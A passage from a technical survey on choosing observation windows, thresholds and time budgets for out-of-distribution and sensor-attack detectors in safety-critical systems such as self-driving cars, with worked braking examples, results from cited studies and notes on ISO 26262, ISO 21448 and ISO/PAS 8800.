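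Both measures could improve because the fixed window was too short for the test. Maaradji and colleagues explain that the chi-square test becomes unreliable when more than a fifth of the frequencies are below five, which is common with 25 traces. The long delay has a related cause. Two sliding windows of 25 contain only post-change data once 50 traces have passed since a sudden change, so a mean delay of 110 suggests that some of the "detections" were false alarms that happened to follow a change. A longer window can let the test detect the change itself, and shrinking the window when variety is low avoids unnecessary waiting.

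The improvement is smaller against a well-chosen fixed window, and the initial size still matters. A fixed window of 100 had an F-score above 0.9 and a mean delay just under 40 traces, so an adaptive window starting at 25 raised alarms earlier but was less accurate. An adaptive window starting at 100 improved on the fixed window's F-score for 16 of the 18 types of change and on its delay for 12.

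The rule would need changes to work for a camera. Neural-network scores are nearly all distinct, so a designer would first have to group them into ranges. The rule also tends to lengthen the window just after a change, when old and new kinds of run are both present, whereas ADWIN shortens its window then.

### Resetting an OOD threshold from human labels

A window can also hold human labels and set the alarm threshold. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, consider systems such as brain-scan classifiers, in which an expert examines every input that the detector flags as OOD. The aim is to miss at most 5 per cent of OOD inputs while sending as few ordinary inputs as possible to the expert. (They call a missed OOD input a "false positive", because they treat in-distribution data as the positive class.)

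The expert also labels a random fifth of the accepted inputs, because the miss rate cannot be estimated from flagged inputs alone. Each OOD input found in this sample counts five times in the estimate. The system adds a safety margin for sampling error and chooses the most permissive threshold that keeps the total at or below 5 per cent. With a chosen probability, the margin is large enough for every threshold, every time the system checks the estimate.

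At first, the expert has to label everything. In simulations, the first usable threshold came after 1,770 inputs when 20 per cent of them were OOD, and after 14,167 when 2.5 per cent were. In both cases about 354 OOD inputs had arrived by then, so the wait is longer when OOD inputs are rarer.

If the kind of OOD input changes, old labels give a misleading miss rate. In one simulation, the mean OOD score moved a quarter of a standard deviation towards the scores of normal inputs. A threshold that had missed 5 per cent of OOD inputs would then miss about 8 per cent. The system therefore uses only the latest labelled OOD inputs, and it signals a change when the lower confidence limit on the miss rate exceeds 5 per cent. A more cautious version then empties the window and sends every input to the expert until it has enough new labels.

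A short window replaces outdated labels sooner but needs a larger safety margin. Under the paper's practical formula, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points with 5,000 labelled OOD inputs and 1.0 with 10,000. These figures exclude the extra uncertainty from labelling only a fifth of accepted inputs. The larger margin requires a stricter threshold, which sends more ordinary inputs to the expert.

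In tests with a restart after each detected change, the 5,000-label window detected the change sooner, but its threshold stayed further from the best possible one. Vishwakarma and colleagues considered 10,000 labels a good compromise. That figure may not transfer to other streams, because about 10,000 OOD inputs had arrived before the change in this test. When one input in five is OOD, replacing 5,000 labels takes at least 25,000 inputs.

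Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *Adaptive Scoring and Thresholding with Human Feedback for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also update the score. They train a small neural network on the labelled inputs, first after every 100 new OOD labels and later less often. With unchanging OOD data and one common starting score, this increased the share of ordinary inputs accepted without review by more than 40 per cent, compared with updating only the threshold.

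The learned score can be a disadvantage just after a change, because it has specialised in the earlier OOD data. In tests that switched from one image collection to another, the new method at first missed more OOD inputs than the threshold-only method but recovered quickly. Shorter windows again sped up recovery and limited the share of ordinary inputs eventually accepted.

Both studies prove their miss-rate guarantees only for unchanging OOD data, and Yamada and colleagues leave change detection to future work. Both studies also assume that the human labels are correct. They test on unfamiliar kinds of image and leave for later study changes such as noise and lower resolution, which are closer to the effect of rain on a camera.

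### A window anchored at the last change

After an alarm, a system may need to re-estimate what is normal, which requires choosing how much old data to use. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (Mahmood, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) tests an anchored window for this purpose. The window starts at the estimated change point, so it is short just after a change. It grows with each new observation up to a maximum of 2,000, then slides.

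Their simulated system predicts an upper limit that radio interference should exceed only 1 per cent of the time. A separate detector compares the last 300 observations with a reference that stays fixed between accepted alarms. For each block of 15 observations, it adds 1 to a CUSUM if the block fits the recent data better than it fits the reference, and subtracts 1 if the fit is worse. An alarm requires a sum of 10, which takes at least 150 observations, and a second test must confirm it. The anchor is the last point at which the sum was zero.

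The table shows how often interference stayed below the predicted limit after the number of transmitters suddenly doubled.

| Data used to update the prediction | Share of time below the limit |
|---|---|
| Last 300 observations | 93.0% |
| From the anchor to the alarm, then frozen | 87.3% |
| From the anchor onwards, up to 2,000 | 97.5% |
| Old and new data, up to 1,000 for each interference level | 98.6% |

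The frozen window excludes most old data but never gains enough new data. The anchored window corrects this but still does worse than the proposed method, which keeps old observations and regroups them into new interference levels after each change. High values are rare, so discarding old ones makes the upper limit less accurate. A plain sliding window of 2,000 observations reached 97.9 per cent in a separate test, so the anchored window's advantage over the 300-observation window comes largely from its greater length.

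Strict OOD thresholds cause a similar shortage after a restart, because a conformal detector needs 999 normal scores before a single frame can raise an alarm at α = 0.001.

The experiment tests ways to update a predictor after an alarm, not ways to raise the alarm sooner. All the methods that waited for an alarm used the same detector. Its median delay was 200 to 370 observations for abrupt changes in interference level and 1,500 to 1,850 for a gradual rise or a change in traffic load alone. It missed about a quarter of the load changes. It also raised about five false alarms in each run of 20,000 observations without a change, and each false alarm made the anchored window discard useful history.

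### When slow drift becomes the new normal

A test with a sliding reference window can miss a slow change. Suppose the mean score rises by 0.001 standard deviations per frame, and both windows hold 100 frames. The expected difference between their means stays at about 0.1 standard deviations. With independent scores and α = 0.001, each look has less than a 1 per cent chance of raising an alarm, even after 3,000 frames, when the mean has risen by three standard deviations. If the reference window is instead fixed before the rise, the expected difference reaches the threshold after about 490 frames, or 24 seconds.

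ADWIN is less vulnerable because its window grows until it finds a difference. During a steady rise of *r* per frame, the means on either side of any cut differ by *r*|W|/2, and the bound is smallest for a cut in the middle. If the whole window lies within the rise, ADWIN signals a change when

$$|W|^3 > \frac{8}{r^2}\ln\frac{4|W|}{\delta}.$$

On the scale from 0 to 1, with δ = 0.01, a rise of 0.001 per frame takes about 460 frames to detect, by which time the score has risen by 0.46. A rise of 0.00001 per frame takes about 10,700 frames, or nine minutes, but by then the score has risen by only 0.11. With a limit on window length, such slow drift would go undetected.

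After the alarm, however, ADWIN discards the oldest scores and uses the changed ones as its reference. The methods differ in when this can happen and in what they detect.

| Method | Needs labels? | What it detects | Can slow drift become the new normal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN on model errors, as in Khan and Sadaoui | Yes | Change in model error | Yes, once it discards older errors |
| ADWIN on OOD scores | No | Change in inputs | Yes, once it discards older scores |
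| Maaradji and colleagues | No | Change in inputs | Yes, even without an alarm |
| Vishwakarma and colleagues | Yes, OOD or not | Rise in missed OOD inputs | No, if experts keep the same definition of normal |
| Yamada and colleagues | Yes, OOD or not | No separate change test; updates score and threshold | No, under the same condition |
| Anchored window of Mahmood and colleagues | No | Change in inputs | Yes, after a true or false alarm |

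False alarms are a second way for slow drift to enter the anchored window's reference. With about one false alarm every 4,000 observations, a drift too slow to detect in that time can enter a little at a time.

Replacing the reference window makes sense if the system also retrains its model on the new data, as in the radio example. Running the detector on ten minutes of rainy frames does not make a driving model trained on clear weather reliable in rain. If those frames replace the clear ones in the reference window, the alarm stops even though the model is still at risk of failing, and the next alarm may come when the sky clears. An OOD detector should therefore adapt only the test window and keep a reference window of data on which the model is known to work.

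## Time and false-alarm budgets in safety-critical systems

After the stream changes, the camera has to deliver a changed frame, the detector has to gather and process evidence, the controller has to choose a response, and the brakes have to take effect. All of this has to happen before the deadline, so the observation window can use only the time that the other stages don't need.

### The time before braking must start

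Suppose a car is travelling at 26.9 m/s (97 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle when heavy rain makes its distance estimates unreliable. If the car brakes at a constant deceleration *a* from speed *v*, it stops after v²/(2a) metres. With the obstacle at distance *D*, the time left for everything before braking is

$$t = \frac{D - v^2/(2a)}{v}.$$

At an assumed deceleration of 8 m/s², stopping takes about 45 metres. An obstacle at 100 metres therefore leaves about 2.0 seconds before braking must start, and one at 60 metres leaves about 0.55 seconds, or 11 frames at 20 frames a second.

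The following table divides this time among the stages, using invented but plausible figures for all except the totals.

| Stage | Obstacle at 100 m | Obstacle at 60 m |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing: wait for the first changed frame | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| Computing the score | 0.03 s | 0.03 s |
| Choosing a response | 0.02 s | 0.02 s |
| Delay before the brakes take effect | 0.20 s | 0.20 s |
| Gathering further evidence | 1.74 s | 0.25 s |
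| Total | 2.04 s | 0.55 s |

Counting the first changed frame, the detector can use 35 frames when the obstacle is 100 metres away but only five when it is 60 metres away, so a 40 per cent shorter distance leaves 86 per cent fewer frames. In the Gaussian model with independent scores and α = 0.001, a moving average over 35 changed frames has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.74 standard deviations. With five frames, the shift has to be about 2.0 standard deviations for the same chance of detection.

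The budget also depends on the conditions the detector is meant to recognise. If rain lowers the deceleration to 5 m/s², the car needs 72 metres to stop. That leaves about 1.0 seconds before it must brake for the obstacle at 100 metres, and it can't stop before the one at 60 metres even if the alarm is immediate. A designer who calculates the budget for a dry road will choose too long a window for detecting rain.

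### The fault-tolerant time interval

Car engineers use a similar budget for electronic faults. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. Safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within this interval (*Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, 2024). Texas Instruments applies the same rule to a vehicle microcontroller, whose self-checks must run often enough for the chip to enter a safe state in time. If a check runs every 100 milliseconds, up to 100 milliseconds of the interval can pass before the next check begins.

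Engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, they judge subjectively when the hazardous event begins and the interval ends. In the braking example, the car would reach the obstacle 100 metres away in 3.7 seconds, but braking can prevent the collision only if it starts within 2.0 seconds. Using the moment of collision as the deadline would make the time budget seem nearly twice as long as it is. *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2021) uses basic equations of motion to calculate these intervals for commercial trucks.

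ISO 26262 also requires engineers to divide the interval appropriately, but *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that the standard gives very little guidance on how. A minimum interval has to cover the worst credible case, so a window based on it will be shorter than most other cases allow. The detector can use the extra time only if it recalculates the deadline as the car drives, for example from the states the car could reach.

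### What standards require and what is only guidance

The fault-tolerant time interval is only an analogy for OOD detection. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) covers only hazards from malfunctioning electronics, not a system's nominal performance. A camera network that misjudges distances in unfamiliar rain may be working as built, with no electronic fault.

ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but its design or specification is inadequate for the situation. It also calls for manufacturers to monitor safety in the field after release. Field monitoring can reveal that a type of car performs badly in fog, but it does not provide a particular car with a warning in time to brake.

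ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses AI in road vehicles, including the risk from inadequate outputs. It describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that a system is safe. It focuses on machine learning, but ISO says it does not detail specific methods such as deep neural networks. UL Solutions, a safety certification company, lists measures after deployment among the standard's topics. The trade publication All About Industries counts run-time safeguards and operational monitoring among the evidence that manufacturers need. The manufacturer therefore has to justify its choice of window and threshold. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) shows how to apply the framework to a learned object detector.

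Aviation guidance comes closer to describing an OOD detector, though it is not law. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to build systems that check whether inputs stay within the specified operating limits, in both range and distribution, and alert users if they do not.

The ISO documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and Part 10 of ISO 26262 is purely informative. But UN Regulation No. 157 is binding for the approval of automated lane-keeping systems in countries that apply it. Such a system must recognise when it has to return control to the driver. If the driver does not respond, the system must start a manoeuvre to minimise risk, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The car in the braking example travels 269 metres in ten seconds, so the system cannot rely on a handover to avoid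 an obstacle 100 metres ahead.

### Why a low average delay can miss the deadline

A detector whose average delay is shorter than the deadline can still raise many alarms too late. For example, a CUSUM built for a shift of δ = 1, with independent Gaussian scores and a threshold of 9.9, has at most a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in the first 200 frames, or ten seconds. If the sum is at zero when the change comes, the mean delay is about 20 frames, well within the 35 available for the obstacle at 100 metres. But in about 6 per cent of cases, a run of low scores delays the alarm past the thirty-fifth frame. The detector would need about 47 frames to catch 99 per cent of changes.

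A designer with a deadline therefore needs two limits, one on the probability of a false alarm over a stated period and one on the probability of no alarm within *d* observations of the change. Das and Ganguly prove both for OT-DETECT, their CUSUM for sensor attacks. Let *h* be the alarm threshold and $X_i$ the evidence that observation *i* adds to the sum. Assume that in normal operation the expected value of $X_i$, given all earlier observations, is at most zero, and that its random variation is no more extreme than Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Then the false-alarm probability over *T* observations satisfies

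$$\Pr(\text{false alarm within } T) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{h^2}{8V}\right), \qquad V = \sum_{i=1}^{T}\sigma_i^2.$$

The limit on missed detections assumes that every observation after the attack begins tends to add evidence, whatever came before. Formally, there must be positive constants θ and *c* such that the expected value of $e^{-\theta X_i}$, given the past, is at most $e^{-c}$. If no false alarm came before the attack, then

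$$\Pr(\text{no alarm in the first } d \text{ attacked observations}) \le e^{\theta h - cd}.$$

Raising *h* lowers the first limit and raises the second. To keep the probability of a false alarm below $\eta_F$ and that of a miss below $\eta_D$, the designer needs a threshold in the range

$$\sqrt{8V\ln\frac{2}{\eta_F}} \;\le\; h \;\le\; \frac{cd - \ln(1/\eta_D)}{\theta}.$$

If the lower end is above the upper end, these limits cannot guarantee that both requirements are met. The designer then has to allow more time, accept more errors or find a score that separates the two conditions better.

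The false-alarm limit can be very conservative. In the Gaussian example with δ = 1, each $\sigma_i$ is 1 and *c* is θ(1 − θ)/2. For the best θ and with both probabilities at 1 per cent, the following table compares Das and Ganguly's limit with one that applies Ville's inequality to each possible start of the change, which is valid here because the evidence is an exact log-likelihood ratio.

| False-alarm period | Threshold from Das and Ganguly's limit | Frames to guarantee detection | Threshold from Ville's inequality | Frames to guarantee detection |
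|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 92 | 287 | 9.9 | 71 |
| 1 hour | 1,747 | 3,872 | 15.8 | 89 |

The thresholds differ so much because Das and Ganguly assume only that the evidence does not trend upwards in normal operation. In this example the evidence falls by 0.5 per frame on average, and ignoring that fall makes the threshold grow with the square root of the period instead of its logarithm. Their weaker assumption holds for more kinds of score, but it makes the guarantee useless for a braking car.

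Even the tighter limit guarantees detection only within 71 frames, but the budget allows 35. For a shift of δ = 2, any threshold from 15.8 to 34 keeps the probability of a false alarm in the first hour and the probability of a miss within 35 frames each at or below 1 per cent. The designer can therefore use the joint calculation to find which changes the detector can reliably catch in time.

Das and Ganguly set the threshold by simulating normal operation and use the theory to check the consequences. They tested OT-DETECT on a simulated system of four water tanks, with an attack after 250 seconds. Raising the threshold from 10 to 50 lengthened the mean delay from 2.3 to 7.9 samples for a strong attack, and from 46 to 279 for a weak one. The share of runs with a false alarm before the attack fell to zero, from 10 per cent in the strong-attack runs and 6 per cent in the weak-attack runs. With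 150 runs per setting, the true rate could still be about 2 per cent.

The guarantees do not apply directly to camera scores, because correlation between neighbouring frames can violate the assumption about normal operation. The limit on misses fails if an attacker can keep some observations from adding evidence.

### Designing a detector that keeps up with the camera

The time a detector spends computing reduces the time budget. *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran, 2022) gives the example of a car at 100 km/h, which travels 28 metres if the detector computes for one second and 2.8 metres if it takes 100 milliseconds.

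Their design method has four steps:

1. Set requirements for AUROC, response time and the number of frames processed per second.
2. Choose a detector suited to the expected changes, and list hardware that could run it.
3. Search for image sizes and other preprocessing settings that preserve AUROC, then store the network's numbers at lower precision to speed it up.
4. Measure response time and throughput on the actual hardware, and adjust the design until it meets every requirement.

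The search uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best settings found so far. It scores each setting by the harmonic mean of its AUROCs for different kinds of OOD data, so a good result on one kind can't hide a bad result on another. With colour images of 26 by 26 pixels, for example, one detector had an AUROC of 0.823 for unusual brightness but only 0.5 for rain.

Yuhas and colleagues tested the method on small robot cars with inexpensive computers. They cut the response time of a detector based on a variational autoencoder by 37.5 per cent and lost 3.5 per cent of the AUROC. For a detector based on the apparent motion between frames, they cut response time by 51.2 per cent and lost 0.7 per cent of the AUROC. On a Raspberry Pi without an accelerator, the original motion detector took 121 milliseconds per decision, or about eight frames a second, and the redesigned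 versions were 32 to 84 per cent faster. On another small computer, the original ran comfortably at 20 frames a second, but only when no other program was using the processor. In a real car, the computer would also have to run the driving software.

A faster detector does not always raise an earlier alarm, because its score may be weaker and need more frames. The faster version of the autoencoder had an average AUROC of 0.802, down from 0.831. If scores from single frames were independent and Gaussian with these AUROCs, the shortest window with 90 per cent power at α = 0.001 would grow from 11 frames to 14. At 20 frames a second, the three extra frames take 150 milliseconds, so the faster version would raise an alarm sooner only if the original took more than about 400 milliseconds to process each frame. The design method does not make this comparison, because it measures accuracy by AUROC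 rather than detection delay.

Throughput matters as much as response time. Cai and Koutsoukos's slowest detector needs about 75 milliseconds per frame. If frames arrive every 50 milliseconds and it processes them all in sequence, it falls another 25 milliseconds behind with each one. The result for the twentieth frame comes 550 milliseconds after that frame arrives, which uses up the whole time budget for the obstacle at 60 metres. After a minute, the detector is 30 seconds behind. Yuhas and colleagues observed such backlogs when they raised the frame rate beyond what their detectors could sustain.

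The simplest remedy is to skip every second frame, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each calculation. This loses little evidence if neighbouring frames are strongly correlated. A designer can also divide the frames between two processors, which stops the backlog from growing, although each result still takes 75 milliseconds. Yuhas and colleagues tried to increase throughput by splitting the detector into a chain of separate programs, but on their hardware this brought no clear benefit and lengthened the autoencoder's response time.

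To check whether a detector can meet a deadline, the designer needs to know its longest credible computing time, because a detector with an acceptable median time can still be late when the processor is busy.

### What a false alarm costs

Unnecessary emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision, and an unnecessary handover gives control to a driver who may not be paying attention. The designer should therefore set a separate false-alarm budget for each response.

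If a response prevents the harm, it is worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds

$$\frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M},$$

where $C_F$ is the cost of responding unnecessarily and $C_M$ the cost of missing a real danger. If an unnecessary emergency stop costs a hundredth as much as a missed danger, the car should stop once the probability exceeds about 1 per cent. A gentle reduction in speed costs far less, so much weaker evidence can justify it.

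Slowing down early also allows more time for gathering evidence. On a dry road, a vehicle 60 metres from an obstacle has 1.75 seconds before it must start braking at 20 m/s, compared with 0.55 seconds at 26.9 m/s. A detector could therefore use a short window and a low threshold to reduce speed, and a longer window with a higher threshold to decide on an emergency stop.

When a detector warns people, frequent false alarms can also lead them to ignore real ones. Suppose a dangerous change occurs once in 100 hours of driving, and a detector catches every one but also raises a false alarm every 10 hours. Then 10 of every 11 alarms are false, even though the average run length to false alarm is 720,000 frames at 20 frames a second.

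Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds for 31 days. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one per bed every eight minutes. Of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms they checked, 89 per cent were false. These figures don't show how many real emergencies staff missed, but nobody can investigate every alarm at that rate with equal care.

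### Predicting danger instead of unfamiliar input

Some alarms on OOD data are correct but unnecessary because the system would have stayed safe. The learned component may cope with the unfamiliar input, and the rest of the system may compensate if it does not. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) therefore argue for predicting safety violations directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas similarly argued for monitoring a model's errors, but Lin and colleagues predict the physical outcome.

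The first example is a simulated cart that moves left and right to balance a pole. A small neural network learned to control the cart and was then tested with different gravity, pole lengths and pole masses. In many of these settings, the cart's movements were very unlikely under the training conditions, yet the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical. An OOD detector would have raised an alarm in runs that needed no intervention.

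For vehicles, the monitor predicts the next five positions from the last five. It calculates the predicted clearance, which is the smallest distance to any obstacle minus a required safety distance, and raises an alarm if this clearance is smaller than a margin for prediction error. The margin is based on how much earlier predictions overestimated the clearance.

The monitor adjusts the margin by adaptive conformal prediction. It keeps a working error rate $q_t$ and sets the margin so that a share $1 - q_t$ of past overestimates fall within it. After each prediction whose outcome is known, it updates the rate:

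$$q_{t+1} = q_t + 0.005\,(0.1 - e_t).$$

Here 0.1 is the target error rate, and $e_t$ is 1 if the overestimate exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. An error lowers $q_t$, which tends to widen the margin, while a series of correct predictions slowly narrows it. In the long run, the share of errors approaches 10 per cent, even if the data distribution keeps changing.

Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated one-tenth-scale car in a corridor and on a racing car among other vehicles. They made the input unfamiliar by removing laser beams or adding noise for the small car, and by adding traffic for the racing car. The table gives the monitor's precision and its recall, meaning the share of collisions it predicted. The retrained version also learned from earlier trajectories that the monitor had predicted badly.

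| Test | Measure | Prediction without a margin | Adaptive margin | Adaptive margin and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five laser beams missing | Recall | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| | Precision | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Strongest laser noise | Recall | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| | Precision | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Five other vehicles | Recall | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| | Precision | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

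The retrained monitor missed few collisions and warned of them 4.75 to 4.93 steps ahead on average, close to the maximum of five. But 21 to 41 per cent of its alarms were false, so predicting danger directly does not remove the false-alarm problem. Lin and colleagues compared the monitor with other ways of setting the margin but not with an OOD detector, so it is unclear whether the monitor or an OOD detector would give fewer unnecessary alarms.

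Much of the success when laser beams were missing came from retraining, which requires earlier examples of the same kind of problem. The recall of 0.56 without retraining is therefore a better estimate of performance when the system first encounters such a problem. The long-run guarantee is also weak over a single drive, because with these settings it allows up to 41 errors in 200 steps, and most of them could occur just before a crash.

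Five steps of warning would not be enough in the braking example. A car that needs 45 metres to stop must predict a collision at least 1.7 seconds ahead, or 34 frames at 20 frames a second, plus the time for computing and for the brakes to take effect. Forecasts usually become less accurate further ahead, so the system would need a larger margin, which would probably cause more false alarms.

The method also assumes that the monitor has error-free data on the map, the vehicle's state and the position of every obstacle. This assumption is reasonable for studying a controller that receives faulty laser data while the monitor has better information. It fails in the rain example, where the monitor would depend on the same unreliable distance estimates as the driving system. If the camera-based estimate puts a stopped car 20 metres too far away, the predicted clearance is too large by about the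 same amount, and the monitor may raise no alarm until it is too late to brake. An OOD detector on the camera images can still respond, because it does not need the obstacle's position.

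## Choosing the window at run time from a safety deadline

Three papers on sensor attacks describe detectors that estimate the detection deadline while the system runs and adjust to meet it. These detectors look for falsified sensor readings, not for inputs unlike a learned model's training data. Their score is the residual, the difference between the actual reading and the one a model of the system predicts. If the model predicts 80 km/h from a car's engine speed and the wheel sensors report 100 km/h, the residual is 20 km/h.

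An OOD detector has the same timing problem but usually has no physical model that predicts the next score.

### From an adjustable drift to an adjustable window

In 2021, Akowuah and Kong, in *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, adapted a CUSUM rather than a window. With $r_t$ for the residual, the sum is

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + |r_t| - \lambda).$$

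A neural network predicts each reading from the recent readings of related sensors, and the residual is the difference between the predicted and actual readings. Residuals smaller than the drift, λ, lower the detector's running sum, so a higher λ causes fewer false alarms but a longer detection delay. The system estimates the safety deadline and then finds a suitable λ in a lookup table, which the designer builds beforehand from test attacks.

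The tests used about 2.5 hours of recorded driving, to which Akowuah and Kong added six kinds of simulated attack. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.8 lengthened the delay from 0.3 to 1.4 seconds when the attacker added a fixed amount to the readings, and from 0.42 to 4.63 seconds when the attacker replayed old readings. Because the type of attack isn't known in advance, λ has to be low enough for the attack that takes longest to detect. The highest listed λ that meets a 2.5-second deadline for all six attacks is 0.5. No listed value meets a 2-second deadline for all six.

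The lookup table gives typical delays, not upper limits. Akowuah and Kong list a delay of 2.56 seconds at λ = 0.8 for readings that the attacker falsified gradually, but they report 1.8 seconds in another experiment with the same attack and setting.

They estimate the deadline from the fastest recorded rise and fall for each sensor. As printed, their formula multiplies the current reading by the possible change instead of adding the two. If a car at 100 km/h can gain at most 10 km/h in a second, the formula gives a maximum speed of 1,100 km/h after one second instead of 110. For a car at rest, it allows for no movement. The calculation also starts from the latest reading, which the attacker may already have falsified.

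Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) adapt the window length to a safety deadline in *Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*. They calculate the deadline from a physical model, starting from an older state estimate that the detector has already cleared.

Akowuah, Fletcher and Kong also adapted the window length in *Variable Window and Deadline-Aware Sensor Attack Detector for Automotive CPS* (2023), but they chose it from a lookup table and predicted the readings with a neural network. They estimated the deadline with ARIMA, a standard method that forecasts a series from its own recent values and errors. They wanted a fast calculation because one earlier method of finding reachable states from data took 39 minutes. But ARIMA gives a single likely path rather than the range of possible ones. An attack can push the system off that path, so harm may come before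 the forecast deadline.

The paper's main test has one attack at 10 seconds and a deadline at 16 seconds. With the fixed window, the alarm came at 17.5 seconds, after the deadline. For the variable window, the paper lists "delays" of 11 to 15 seconds. These appear to be clock times, which would put the alarms one to five seconds after the attack. The test tries several window lengths on the same attack. It shows that a shorter window gives an earlier alarm, but not how reliably the system would choose a window that meets the deadline. The paper also excludes attacks on the car's vision system, the component most similar to the camera models that OOD detectors monitor.

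### Calculating the deadline from reachable states

Zhang and colleagues assume a linear system:

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + v_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, such as speed or position, and $u_t$ is the control input, such as throttle. A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, and B describes the effect of the control input. The disturbance $v_t$ covers noise and modelling error and never exceeds a size ε. At every step, the method does the following:

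1. Take the newest state estimate that has left the detection window. The detector raised no alarm about it, so the method trusts it.
2. From that state, calculate bounds on where the system could be after one step, two steps and so on, for every control input the actuators allow.
3. Find the first step at which these bounds include an unsafe state. The step before it is the deadline.
4. Set the window length equal to the deadline, up to a chosen maximum.
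5. If the window has become shorter, recheck the readings that it would otherwise skip.

The second step has to allow for every possible control input because a controller that acts on false readings might do anything.

The small test vehicle of Zhang and colleagues provides a one-dimensional example. Converted to speed in metres per second, their model is

$$s_{t+1} = 0.8435\,s_t + 0.2995\,u_t,$$

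with $u_t$ between 0 and 7.7 and 20 steps per second. Safe speeds are from 2 to 10 m/s. Suppose the last trusted speed is 4 m/s and there is no disturbance. The lowest possible speed comes from zero throttle at every step, and the highest from full throttle.

| Steps after the trusted state | Lowest speed | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.37 m/s | 5.68 m/s |
| 2 | 2.85 m/s | 7.10 m/s |
| 3 | 2.40 m/s | 8.29 m/s |
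| 4 | 2.02 m/s | 9.30 m/s |
| 5 | 1.71 m/s | 10.15 m/s |

The fifth step could be unsafe in either direction, so the deadline is four steps, or 0.2 seconds. A disturbance of 0.01 m/s per step would lower the slowest speed at the fourth step to 1.99 m/s and cut the deadline to three steps. With a trusted speed of 3 m/s, the deadline is two steps.

Finding the exact set of reachable states takes a lot of computation when there are several state variables. Zhang and colleagues instead enclose the set in a box, calculating only how far it can extend in each direction. The box contains every state the system can reach and may also contain some it cannot. If the model is correct, the calculated deadline can therefore be too early but not too late.

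Even so, this deadline is later than the one a designer needs. It marks the last step at which the system is certainly safe, and by then a response may be too late to keep it safe. In the example, a car at 2.02 m/s with no throttle becomes unsafe at the next step. The method also counts the deadline from the trusted state, so most of that time has already passed when the window fills. A designer would have to subtract the response time, as in the braking time budget, or treat every state from which recovery is impossible as unsafe. In *Sensor Attack Detection and Recovery in Cyber-Physical Systems*, the summary of a follow-on project that ran from 2023 to 2025, Kong argues that researchers have paid too little attention to the link between detection and recovery.

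### Shrinking, growing and capping the window

Unlike ADWIN, which changes its window when the data change, a deadline-based method can shrink its window while the residuals stay the same, because the system has moved closer to danger.

Suppose the window shrinks from ten steps to four at step 100. A four-step window ending at step 100 would miss several readings that were still under test, so the detector first checks the four-step windows ending at steps 93 to 99, then the current one. When the window grows, no recheck is necessary because the longer window skips no readings. It also retests some readings that the method had already accepted.

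The maximum window length comes from tests before deployment. Zhang and colleagues simulated an aircraft's pitch control under an attack that lasted 15 steps, or 0.3 seconds, with 100 runs for each window length from 0 to 100. They counted a run as having excessive false alarms if its false-alarm rate exceeded 10 per cent, or about five false alarms a second. Longer windows reduced the number of such runs but missed more attacks, because old readings dilute short events. No run missed the attack with windows of up to 35 steps, and three in 100 missed it at 40, which Zhang and colleagues chose as the maximum.

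This maximum window length is specific to the attack tested. If normal residuals are negligible, a 15-step attack within a 40-step window raises an alarm only when its residuals average at least about 2.7 times the threshold. The same procedure would give a lower maximum for a weaker or shorter attack.

### Fewer missed deadlines, more false alarms

Zhang and colleagues tested the adaptive window on five simulated systems under three kinds of attack. A bias attack replaces readings with arbitrary values, a delay attack holds them back, and a replay attack substitutes old ones. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 in each case.

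| System | Attack | Missed deadline, adaptive | Missed deadline, fixed | Excessive false alarms, adaptive | Excessive false alarms, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft pitch | Bias | 0 | 96 | 73 | 42 |
| | Delay | 0 | 97 | 3 | 2 |
| | Replay | 0 | 100 | 34 | 8 |
| Vehicle turning | Bias | 0 | 34 | 71 | 5 |
| | Delay | 76 | 100 | 13 | 0 |
| | Replay | 10 | 36 | 40 | 3 |
| Electrical circuit | Bias | 0 | 65 | 54 | 44 |
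| | Delay | 0 | 73 | 4 | 3 |
| | Replay | 0 | 92 | 13 | 5 |
| Motor position | Bias | 0 | 59 | 82 | 47 |
| | Delay | 3 | 89 | 3 | 3 |
| | Replay | 0 | 46 | 3 | 3 |
| Quadrotor | Bias | 7 | 99 | 73 | 55 |
| | Delay | 0 | 87 | 6 | 2 |
| | Replay | 0 | 59 | 6 | 2 |

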